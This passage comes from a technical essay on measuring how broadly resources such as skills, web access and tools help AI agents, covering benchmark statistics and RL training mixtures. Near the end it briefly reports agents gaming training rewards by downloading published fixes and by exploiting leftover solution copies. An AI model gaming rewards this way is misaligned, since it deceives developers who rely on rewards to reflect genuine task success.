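| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use accounts for 70% of the sum of absolute values. Planning has a negative value on both HotpotQA and GSM8K, with a 95% interval of −0.055 to −0.003 on HotpotQA. Reflection has almost no value on HotpotQA but considerable value on GSM8K.

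The figure for tool use is probably too high, because the tool-use component in Liu's harness included the command for submitting a final answer. Agents without this component may have scored close to zero partly because they had no proper way to submit an answer.

The agent with all five components was never clearly the best. On HotpotQA, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.177 for the full set. On GSM8K, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.43, and the full set 0.24. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the best subset scored 0.441 on HotpotQA and the full set 0.372, a gap that could be due to chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone and the full set were practically equal, at 0.396 and 0.398.

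Only the HotpotQA comparison with the 8B model was run with multiple seeds. In the other settings, the highest-scoring of the many subsets will tend to have benefited from luck. For example, tool use alone scored 0.284 in the first HotpotQA run, well above its later average. The repeated results are also less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. When components were added to tool use one at a time, memory, planning and structured reasoning made no statistically detectable difference, and reflection lowered the score by 0.040.

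*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a plain data-exploration agent with versions that had planning, memory or several cooperating agents. The additions mostly lowered scores for the three models tested, though planning produced small gains in some settings. Those models were also small or inexpensive, so neither study shows that extra components hurt the strongest current models.

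### Whether returns diminish

Returns diminish if adding a resource to a set of resources never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. If this were always true, a resource would never help a better-equipped agent more than it helps an agent with no other resources. Two keys to the same lock have diminishing returns, but keys to two locks on the same door don't, because neither key opens the door without the other.

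Lyu and colleagues find diminishing returns on average for their three resources. Liu reports the opposite for harness components. In 183 of 325 comparisons on HotpotQA, a component added more to the score when it joined the larger of two sets of components. For instance, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when the agent also had planning and reflection.

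These results conflict less than they seem to. The 183 cases are 56% of the total, with a 95% interval from 43% to 66%. Random error alone would produce about 50% if every component had the same effect in every set. Liu relies more on the typical ratio of the two gains, which was 0.52, whereas diminishing returns would require at least 1. But random error can also pull that ratio well below 1 when the true gains are close to zero.

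The repeated runs also suggest that some of the reinforcement was luck. In the first HotpotQA run, reasoning and reflection had an interaction of +0.126 for an agent with tools, but the average over ten seeds was +0.045. A model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount also predicted held-out scores better than one with an interaction for every pair of components.

Results on individual tasks are noisy in the other study too. Averages over 194 failures show diminishing returns, but the scores for individual failures met the condition exactly in only 25% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. Each combination had only three to five revisions, so many of the exceptions could be due to chance.

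The two studies also varied different kinds of resources. A specification gives a model facts it can use, whereas an instruction to plan uses up some of a limited number of steps and may distract a small model. It is plausible that sources of the same facts replace each other while procedures sometimes work only in combination, but nobody has tested both kinds in one design.

Whether resources replace or reinforce one another affects how well they can be chosen one at a time. If returns diminish, repeatedly adding the resource with the largest gain for its cost works fairly well. Lyu and colleagues found that this method captured 80% to 99% of the best achievable gain on the short problems. It can fail when resources are strong complements, because neither key to a two-lock door looks worth adding first. Liu claims that the method fails this way on GSM8K, stopping after it adds tool use,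 but the reported scores don't support this. Adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best score of any subset.

### What a breadth score has to state

Suppose web access noticeably raises a coding agent's pass rate on 60 of 100 tasks when the agent has no documentation, but on only 5 when the documentation is already in its folder (invented figures). Both 60% and 5% are correct breadth scores for web access, so a breadth score has no definite meaning without a list of the agent's other resources.

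The right list of resources depends on the purpose. To predict what training will reinforce, the researcher should use the resources that the training harness supplies, because those determine how much using the web adds during training. For an agent that may work in many harnesses, an average over the likely combinations of resources is better. The Banzhaf value is a reasonable default if nothing is known about which combinations are likely, but it gives combinations that no developer would build the same weight as any others.

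Jarmak advises that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to catch the first unsupported claim about a component, with factorial tests where the budget allows. That may be adequate for deciding whether to keep a component in a product, but it can mislead when measuring breadth, because close substitutes can each look narrow even if many tasks need at least one of them. If removing either the web or the documentation alone doesn't lower performance, the researcher should remove both. A large drop would show that the agent depends on having some way to look things up, and that it would gain much more from either source when it lacks the other.

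## From effects on single tasks to breadth across many

To say how broadly a resource helps, a researcher has to combine its effects on the separate tasks in a suite. Let d(t) be the effect on task t and w(t) the weight of that task, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted mean effect is

sum over t of [w(t) × d(t)],

and the share of tasks helped is

sum of w(t) over the tasks where d(t) exceeds a stated threshold.

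With equal weights, these are an ordinary average and an ordinary fraction.

### Equal means, different breadth

Suppose a suite has ten equally weighted tasks and the threshold is 0.05. Resource A, a slightly larger token budget, adds 0.10 to the pass rate on every task. Resource B, a tool for reading an obscure file format, adds 1.00 on the one task that includes such a file and nothing on the other nine. Resource C, web access, adds 0.30 on six tasks but lowers the pass rate by 0.20 on the other four, because the agent relies on outdated forum answers.

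| Resource | Mean effect | Share helped | Share harmed | Standard deviation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 10% | 0% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |

The mean effect is the same for all three resources, so it can't show that A helps everywhere and B almost nowhere. The share of tasks helped does show this, but it doesn't reflect the size of the effects, and a resource that added 0.50 on every task would also score 100%, like A. Neither measure shows that C does harm, so a claim about breadth also needs the share of tasks harmed, the weighted fraction of tasks on which the resource lowers expected reward by more than the threshold. The standard deviation measures how unequal the effects are, but it can't distinguish a resource that helps with few tasks from one that helps with some and harms others.

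The shares depend on the threshold. At 0.15, resource A helps with no tasks, while B helps with one. The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing the results, or plot the share helped at every threshold from 0 to 1. The area under that curve, minus the area under the matching curve for harm, equals the mean effect. This difference is 1 × 0.10 for A, 0.1 × 1.00 for B, and 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.20 for C. Together, the curves show the size of the mean and whether it comes from many small effects or a few large ones.

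### Ceilings, floors and normalised gain

If an agent passes a task with probability p without a resource, the effect can't be higher than 1 − p or lower than −p. On a task the agent always solves without the resource, the effect can show harm but no benefit. If the agent fails every time with or without the resource, the effect is zero, even if the resource brings it much closer to a solution.

These zeros are correct for predicting what training will reinforce in the present agent, because attempts with and without the resource earn the same reward. But they are little help in estimating how useful the resource would be to a weaker agent or on harder tasks of the same kind.

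A common adjustment for ceilings is the normalised gain, which the physicist Richard Hake used in 1998 to compare physics courses:

normalised gain = (pass rate with − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that a resource achieves. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for agents given written instructions. The instructions raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5 from 51.5% to 67.3% and that of MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1% to 34.9%. The gains in percentage points are similar (15.8 and 16.8), but the normalised gains are 33% and 21%.

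Normalised gain is unstable when the starting pass rate is near 100%. It is undefined at 100%, and a drop from 95% to 90% gives −100%, while a rise from 5% to 10% gives only about +5%. It also doesn't measure the plain difference in reward, which is what training responds to. It is more useful for comparing whole suites of different difficulty than for summarising single tasks.

### What a few runs can show about one task

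Many benchmarks make three attempts at each task in each arm. If the agent passes half the time, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/3 + 0.25/3) ≈ 0.41,

about four times the effect of resource A. Even if a resource does nothing, it will appear to help with 34% of such tasks and harm 34%.

Suppose resource A raises the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.60 on every task. With three runs per arm on each task, it will appear to help on 44% of tasks and hurt on 25%. The mean effect is much more reliable because the errors partly cancel out. Over 100 such tasks, its standard error is 0.04. Classifying single tasks takes far more runs. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 on one task requires about 100 runs per arm.

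Even when the single effects are too noisy to classify, the researcher can estimate how much the true effects vary:

variance of true effects ≈ variance of measured effects − average noise variance.

For each task, the noise variance is the sum over both arms of p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs. Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.45 (variance 0.20) and the average noise variance is 0.17. Subtracting the noise variance leaves about 0.03 for the variance of the true effects, a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, which is less than half the measured figure. This calculation needs at least two runs per arm because noise can't be estimated from a single run.

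*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) expresses a similar split as an intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from real differences rather than noise between runs. In the example, this correlation would be about 0.16. The paper warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks, because differences in difficulty then look like differences between the systems. Subtracting one arm from the other within each task avoids that error.

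Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much counting the tasks whose pass rate rose or fell can mislead. They compared a model before and after further training, rather than with and without a resource, but the statistical problem is the same. Across 507 business tasks, the observed pass rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 164 tasks, and about 25 would do so by chance if nothing had changed.

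### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues tested written instructions called skills. A skill is a folder of guidance for a class of problems, often with scripts or reference files. One skill describes the standard method for estimating how often a river will flood, including which functions to call. With this skill, average success on the task that used it rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight domains. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, with three attempts per task in each arm. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, and so did every domain. The last column of the table shows the normalised gain calculated from the average pass rates in each domain.

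| Domain | Tasks | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 50 |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 21 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 18 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 12.6 | 21 |
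| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 11.6 | 19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 9.7 | 18 |

The gains were widespread but very unequal. On the ten tasks that benefited most, skills added an average of 67 points. Those ten tasks account for nearly half of the overall mean gain, and the other 77 gained an average of about 10 points.

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 tasks, so they helped on at most 74 of the 87, or 85%. The evidence of harm is weak because the largest loss was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts, and the standard error for a single task can be as high as 10 points. The gains on the top ten tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

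However, the way Li and colleagues chose the tasks inflates the apparent breadth. Reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. The contributor instructions also required tasks to be significantly easier with skills. Only 87 of 400 submissions survived, though some were removed by other checks, such as those for realism and leaked answers. Suppose reviewers rejected one task with no effect for every task they kept. Including those tasks would lower the mean gain to 8.3 points, and skills would help on at most 43% of tasks.

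This kind of filtering makes sense for comparing skills or agents, because a task whose results never change with skills adds cost and little information. But a researcher measuring breadth needs to count those tasks.

Li and colleagues also chose skills from the top quarter for quality, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, and they call the result an optimistic scenario. Each task came with skills suited to it, so the 16.6 points measure the value of having good, relevant instructions on whatever task comes up. Any one skill may be as narrow as resource B, and measuring its breadth would require giving the agent that same skill on all 87 tasks.

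### An audit with almost no gain

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks from another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, once with a skill and once without. Each run's score was the fraction of unit tests the finished program passed. With a skill, the mean score rose by 0.34 percentage points. Scores rose on three tasks, by 18.2, 14.3 and 4.0 points, fell by 20.0 on one, and didn't change on the other 45. Skills therefore helped on 6% of the tasks, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17% if the tasks are a random sample.

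| Score without the skill | Tasks | Average score without | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 37 | 98% | −0.5 |
| 50% to 90% | 10 | 69% | +3.6 |
| Below 50% | 2 | 24% | 0.0 |

Ceilings explain much of the difference from SkillsBench. Perfect scores on every task would have raised the mean by only 11 points in the audit, compared with 66 in SkillsBench. But ceilings don't explain all of it, because the normalised gain was also lower in the audit, at 3% overall and 12% for the ten tasks in the middle group, compared with about 25% in SkillsBench.

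Task selection probably accounts for much of the rest. Zhou and colleagues used the full public set of tasks, including those on which the skill made no difference. Their tasks were also all in software engineering, where SkillsBench found one of its smaller gains. The skills differed too, so no one can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

With one run per arm, the audit can't show whether any single change was real. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that a single-run pass rate on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researcher picks. Noise is less likely to explain the 45 unchanged scores, since it would normally have made more of them differ. But the audit could easily have missed a skill that raised the chance of success by a few points on many tasks.

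A skill can also increase token use without changing the score. On 12 of the 37 tasks near the ceiling, the agent used at least 1.5 times as many tokens with the skill and scored no higher. If the reward penalized token use, the skill would probably have counted as harmful on those tasks, though one pair of runs is weak evidence about token use as well.

### Tests from October 2026

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills improved the pass rate in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, averaging 12.8. The gain on the benchmark's own tasks is therefore real, though somewhat smaller than in the earlier comparison.

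On 32 tasks (37%), skills helped in some configurations and harmed in others. Chance alone could produce most of this pattern. If an agent passes a task 10% of the time with or without skills, three runs per arm in each of nine configurations have a 75% chance of showing at least one gain and at least one loss.

Some of the harm seems real. On a scheduling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex harness passed all three attempts without skills and ran out of time on all three with them. The skills recommended integer programming, and in one failed attempt the agent got the formulation wrong, corrected it and then kept debugging the search until time ran out. One of its successful attempts without skills used a simpler method. The task also had one of the two largest losses in the original SkillsBench results.

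For the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, Cheng and colleagues tried alternatives from two public marketplaces. They started with 37,596 popular skills and chose the five most relevant to each task. The table gives pass rates as percentages, with the marketplace figure averaged over the five alternatives.

| Configuration | No skill | SkillsBench's skill | Marketplace skills |
|---|---|---|---|
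| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

For GPT-5.5, the gain fell from 13 points to 4. These tasks had already passed SkillsBench's filter, so the marketplace skills would probably add even less on an unfiltered suite.

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven models on the SkillsBench tasks and 520 tasks from two other benchmarks. Over all 607 tasks, skills gave every model only a small gain. The paper then selected 103 tasks on which skills had clearly helped stronger models, and helped them more than weaker ones. On those tasks, skills raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the score of the weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, by 8.8.

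Both figures partly result from the selection, which favours lucky results and required weaker models to benefit less. Even at face value, a gain of 31.1 points on 103 tasks comes to only 5.3 points when spread over 607. The selected tasks are useful for studying why weaker models fail to follow instructions, which was their purpose, but not for estimating how often skills help.

A more direct test of breadth gives one resource to an agent on many tasks that played no part in creating it. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, had GPT-5.4 write skills from records of earlier runs, and then tested the same model on other tasks from the same benchmark. In some of their conditions, a single skill served a whole domain, such as car insurance. They tried six ways of producing skills, with these results:

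| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass rate without skills (%) | Change with skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox-Bench (customer and employee support) | 514 | 48.9 | −0.5 to +3.8 |
| APEX-Agents (banking, law and consulting) | 480 | 26.6 | +0.4 to +1.6 |

A ceiling effect can't explain these small gains, because the agent failed more than half of its attempts without skills. The gains might be small because a model wrote the skills, whereas SkillsBench used curated ones. Three of the 48 single-domain results were losses with a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

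Kang and colleagues also warn that the company hosting a model may change it between runs, a problem that repeated runs don't remove. They took many of their results for the agent without skills from earlier runs. In a pilot on 24 consulting tasks, that agent passed 33.8% of the earlier attempts but only 25.8% of new ones. A shift like that affects many tasks at once, so it can look like a small but very broad effect of the resource, or hide a real one. Running the agent with and without the resource over the same period guards against this.

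The October results support SkillsBench on SkillsBench's own tasks, but are closer to the audit on wider collections. Good instructions can help a great deal when matched to a task that needs them, but the average gain over an unfiltered set of tasks seems to be a few points. The audit found no change on 92% of tasks, which probably understates how broadly skills help, because so many of its tasks were already near the maximum score.

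### From the suite to other tasks

A researcher can estimate the mean effect on a fixed suite as precisely as desired by running every task more often. For a claim about a wider population of tasks, there is a second source of error, because other tasks might have given a different mean. With M tasks drawn at random and n runs per arm,

variance of the mean effect = (variance of true effects + noise variance of one run per arm / n) / M.

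More runs shrink only the noise term. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this for pass rates with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The standard error is 0.025 when all 400 attempts are treated as independent, but almost three times as large, 0.073, when the 20 tasks are treated as the sample.

The gains on the ten most responsive tasks in SkillsBench give a rough lower bound on how much gains vary across tasks. Even if the other 77 tasks all had the same gain, the standard deviation across tasks would be about 19 points. If the tasks were a random sample of the work of interest, the 95% interval around the mean gain of 16.6 points would then extend at least 4 points on either side.

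The tasks weren't a random sample, and those from one domain may resemble one another, so a new domain is a harder test. The eight domain gains have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If domains were random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the gain in a ninth would run from about 0 to 33 points. Li and colleagues caution that their results from terminal tasks may not apply to agents that use graphical interfaces, work in teams or run for very long periods.

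A small suite can miss the effect of a narrow resource altogether. If a resource helps with one task in ten, a random suite of 20 tasks has a 12% chance of including none of them. For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones. Suppose the researcher has 600 runs per arm, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.30 across tasks, and the agent passes about half its attempts. The standard error of the mean effect is 0.048 with 60 tasks run ten times each, and 0.036 with 200 tasks run three times each. Three runs per task still allow the researcher to separate real variation from noise.

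## Weighting tasks by what the agent is trained on

A benchmark usually gives each task equal weight. Its designers chose the tasks for being realistic, difficult, or easy to grade, reasons that have little to do with how often a training run samples similar tasks. The benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to what training will reinforce, which depends on the training mixture.

Switching from benchmark weights to training weights can reverse a ranking. Two of the three invented resources, A and B, each had a mean effect of 0.10 on ten equally weighted tasks, as did the third. Resource A, the larger token budget, adds 0.10 on every task, so its mean is 0.10 under any weights. Resource B, the tool for an obscure file format, adds 1.00 on one task and nothing on the others, so its mean equals that task's weight. If 2% of training tasks involve such files, B's mean effect is 0.02, a fifth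 of A's. If 40% do, it is 0.40, four times A's. The order reverses at 10%, the task's weight in the suite.

Resource C, web access, adds 0.30 where it helps and subtracts 0.20 where it misleads the agent. If h is the weight of the tasks where it helps, its mean effect is 0.5h − 0.2. C beats A when h is above 60%, and does more harm than good when h is below 40%. A resource's mean effect depends on the task mixture unless the resource has the same effect on every task. POWER has a similar dependence because it averages over a stated distribution of reward functions.

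### Tasks, attempts and tokens

The share of training that goes to one kind of task can vary widely depending on what the researcher counts. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task at once. The table shows three shares, as percentages, from the second stage of training.

| Kind of task | Tasks in the pool | Running slots | Attempts per update |
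|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 24.8 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Software repair | 36.1 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Terminal work | 24.6 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Feature development | 14.4 | 35.0 | 25 |

A slot holds one task while the agent makes eight attempts at it. Feature development, in which the agent builds a whole new feature from a specification, got the most slots because its attempts are slow. It made up 14% of the tasks and 35% of the slots, but 25% of the attempts the model learned from, because each update to the model used eight tasks of each kind.

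Attempts are the best of these three measures for weighting per-task effects. Dataset size can be a poor guide to how many attempts each task gets. *AgentRL* (2025) describes a run on five kinds of agentic task that repeated the smaller datasets until each kind came up about equally often.

Attempts also differ in length. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on open models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, profiles 25 sources of training tasks and finds that the average number of tokens per attempt varies by a factor of 90 across them. Whether long attempts count for more depends on how the training algorithm averages over tokens. If half the attempts in a batch have 10,000 tokens and half have 100,000, averaging over all tokens in the batch gives the long attempts 91% of the weight. Xiaomi instead averages within the group of attempts at each task, which gives long and short tasks the same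 total weight.

A single decision, such as one web search at the start, takes about the same number of tokens in a short attempt as in one ten times as long. The batch-wide average counts it equally in both, but Xiaomi's method counts it a tenth as much in the long attempt, because it makes up a tenth as large a share of that attempt's tokens. Token shares are therefore suitable weights only for a habit that recurs throughout an attempt, such as writing notes every few steps, and only if every token in the batch counts equally.

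### Groups that teach nothing

The core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is scoring each attempt against its group's average, as in the example of the coding agent's eight tries at the library bug. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average. Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses it unchanged.

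If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Suppose a group has G attempts, each of which passes independently with probability p. They all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table gives this chance for groups of eight.

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group |
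|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

*PATS* (2026) derives the same formula, shows that it peaks at p = 1/2, and warns that real tasks depart from the idealised model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that the formula tracked the fraction of wasted groups almost perfectly through a training run, though on 6,000 simplified prompts.

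The formula applies to one task at a time. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest has an average pass rate of 0.50 but never produces a mixed group. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had a model attempt each task eight times before training, and it never succeeded on 83% of the feature development tasks. Only 15% of them gave a mixed result, compared with 22% of the software repairs and 56% of the terminal tasks in the pool. If training had sampled the three kinds equally, and tasks uniformly within each kind, terminal tasks would have supplied about 60% of the mixed groups. This figure is rough because one model screened the terminal tasks and another screened the rest.

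Multiplying each task's effect by its chance of a mixed group usually counts the same thing twice. Suppose the coding agent searches the web in half its attempts. On an ordinary bug, it passes 60% of the time when it searches and 40% when it doesn't. On a very hard bug, it passes 2% of the time when it searches and never when it doesn't. The overall pass rates are 0.50 and 0.01, so the chances of a mixed group are 0.99 and 0.08.

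Searching raises the pass rate by 0.20 on the ordinary bug and by 0.02 on the hard one. When advantages only subtract the group's average, training also pushes towards searching ten times as strongly on the ordinary bug, averaged over many groups. Groups on the hard bug rarely contain both passes and failures, but when a group of eight has a single success, that success gets an advantage of 7/8. Multiplying each bug's average push by its chance of a mixed group would raise the ratio from ten to well over a hundred. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation instead lowers the ratio from ten to about seven for groups of eight.

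The chance of a mixed group matters more when the agent always uses the resource. If the agent opens every obscure file with the file tool and always succeeds, granting the tool has an effect of 1.00, but no group is mixed because every attempt passes, so training has nothing left to reinforce. A researcher should therefore check that the tasks behind a large mean effect still give mixed groups.

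Mixed groups don't guarantee much learning, either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy improved in only some of those settings. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that some tasks dominate the updates even when all tasks are sampled equally often, because their gradients, which determine how the model's weights change, are much larger. Attempt shares are the best weights most researchers can get, but they only approximate each task's influence on training.

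### How the weights change during training

Developers often remove tasks before training starts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues dropped the 53% of terminal tasks that the model had solved in all eight screening attempts. NVIDIA applied the same rule to a set of competitive programming problems, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that only about 3,500 remained. DeepSeek kept a synthetic task for general agents only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Removing tasks that the model always solves could remove every task on which resource B matters, because the tool works so well, and B's weight in training would then be zero.

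Filtering during training can make published batch proportions understate the influence of hard tasks. Xiaomi discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and keeps generating new ones until each source of tasks has filled its quota. Suppose two sources each need 100 mixed groups of eight attempts, and the agent passes half its attempts at tasks from one source and 5% at tasks from the other. It must generate about 101 groups for the first source and 297 for the second. The batch is split evenly, but three-quarters of the attempts are at the harder tasks. The right weight for per-task effects is the number of attempts generated, including those later discarded, because discarding a group whose advantages are all zero doesn't change what the model learns.

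A curriculum changes the weights on purpose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that keeps each domain's share of tasks fixed, moves from easy to hard tasks within each domain, and retests the tasks when progress levels off. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) favours the tasks that are furthest from being solved. The weights in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) also depend on how fast each task is improving.

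Zhang, Zhou and colleagues allocated 20% of sampling to unsolved tasks, 20% to tasks from the earlier stage and 60% to tasks the model had solved at least once, favoring those it solved in about two of eight attempts. In a test on feature development, which had no earlier-stage tasks, this scheme scored 3 points higher than uniform sampling (95% interval −2 to 9). The model solved 33 previously unsolved tasks under uniform sampling, compared with 15 under the weighted scheme. The choice of scheme thus affects which tasks the agent learns from, even if it makes little difference to the score.

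The weights would shift even without any of these measures. As an agent's pass rate on a task rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures falls from 99% to 34%. On a harder task, a rise from 0.01 to 0.30 increases that chance from 8% to 94%. Learning therefore shifts from easy tasks to hard ones, and the resources that help on hard tasks gain weight. Some developers also train on different kinds of task in succession. *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts general tool use before the other agent stages because they depend on it. A researcher should measure effects on several saved versions of the agent, and weight each version's results by the task mixture in use at that point in training.

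### What developers disclose

Technical reports on open models now give enough detail to set rough weights. Useful figures appear in DeepSeek's report, Xiaomi's latest report and its earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and *Rufus-Air*.

| Model | Disclosed tasks for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Search 50,275; software repair 24,667; problems solved by running code 5,908; general tool use 4,417 |
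| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | Search 150,000; code 120,000; general 50,000 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026), one stage | Multiple-choice science questions about 55%; tool calling 30%; structured output 15% |
| Rufus-Air (September 2026), first agent stage | General tool use 10,000, in 1,000 synthetic environments, before filtering |
| MiMo-V2.6 (October 2026) | Coding 68%; visual design 13%; general tool use 12%; cybersecurity 4%; context following 3% |

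The task counts don't show how often training samples each kind of task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the number of tasks, the number of environments and the number of attempts at each task-environment pair as separate quantities, and a task count gives only the first. The percentages for MiMo-V2.6 are closer to what a researcher needs, though they could describe either the whole pool of tasks or each batch.

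Mixtures differ widely even in these figures. Search makes up 59% of DeepSeek's agent tasks and 47% of those for MiMo-V2-Flash, but it has no category of its own in the later Xiaomi mixture. DeepSeek added some tasks because a search tool measurably improved results on them. Those tasks should count because the agent learns from them, although choosing a benchmark's tasks this way would exaggerate how broadly search helps.

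A mixture also has to specify which resources are available for each kind of task. In early experiments, Xiaomi's agents passed software repair tasks by downloading the published fixes, so the company cut the coding environments off from the network. Training on those tasks can't reinforce useful web searches, even if web access would help with ordinary repairs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem on feature tasks. In one early run, 43% of the attempts that earned a reward had exploited copies of the solution left on the system. Access to old files was therefore very valuable in that mixture until the researchers removed the copies.

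Developers of leading closed models generally describe their training data only in broad terms. They don't publish the list of environments, how often they sample each one, what they filter out or how the proportions change during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also finds that companies are most opaque about training data and training compute.

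### When the mixture is unknown

A researcher who doesn't know the true weights can still calculate the score under several plausible mixtures, report the range, and state which rankings hold in all of them. The table does this for three resources with invented effects. Its last three columns show each resource's mean effect under mixtures based on the disclosed figures, counting code-running problems as coding and everything except coding and search as "other".

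| Resource | Coding | Search | Other | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Larger token budget | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| File recovery | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Web access ranges from 0.04 to 0.25, while the token budget stays at about 0.10. Both rank above file recovery in all three mixtures, and would in any other mixture of these kinds of task, because each has a larger effect than file recovery on every kind. That condition is easy to check without guessing the weights.

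Web access and the token budget swap ranks depending on the training mixture. Web access ranks higher if search makes up more than 21% of a mixture that is otherwise all coding, or more than 9% of a mixture with no coding. A researcher who doesn't know the whole mixture may still be able to find out whether search is a large part of it, and that could be enough to determine which ranks higher.

The same method works on real results. Across the eight SkillsBench domains, the gains from written instructions ranged from 9.7 to 28.8 points. Any mixture of these domains therefore has a mean gain within that range, so a particular developer's mean gain could be far from the benchmark's average of 16.6 points but would still be positive. This assumes that each domain's tasks resemble the developer's own, which is doubtful given how SkillsBench selected them.

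Choosing which mixtures to include takes some judgement. Natural candidates are the disclosed mixtures, equal weights, and a mixture that gives more weight to the work the developer sells its agent for. The disclosed mixtures all come from open models, and closed developers may train on something quite different. Including every possible mixture is safer but can make the range too wide to be useful. For resource B, the mean could then be anything from 0 to 1.

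### Near-copies and families of tasks

One objection to any score of this kind is that similar tasks inflate it. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks in a suite are near-copies of the library bug, and web access adds 0.25 on each of those and nothing on the other 40. Its mean effect is 0.15 and it helps with 60% of tasks, although it has proved useful for only one kind of problem.

The usual response is to group tasks into families. If the 40 other tasks form eight families of five, the suite has nine families, and web access helps with one of them, or 11%. If each family is weighted equally, the mean effect falls to 0.03.

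Some methods automatically correct for copied tasks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, which takes its weights from the equilibrium of a game between a player who picks agents and a player who picks tasks. Adding a copy of a task doesn't bias the result, so evaluators can include every task they have. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copies cannot give important tasks more weight and may judge agents on just a few tasks.

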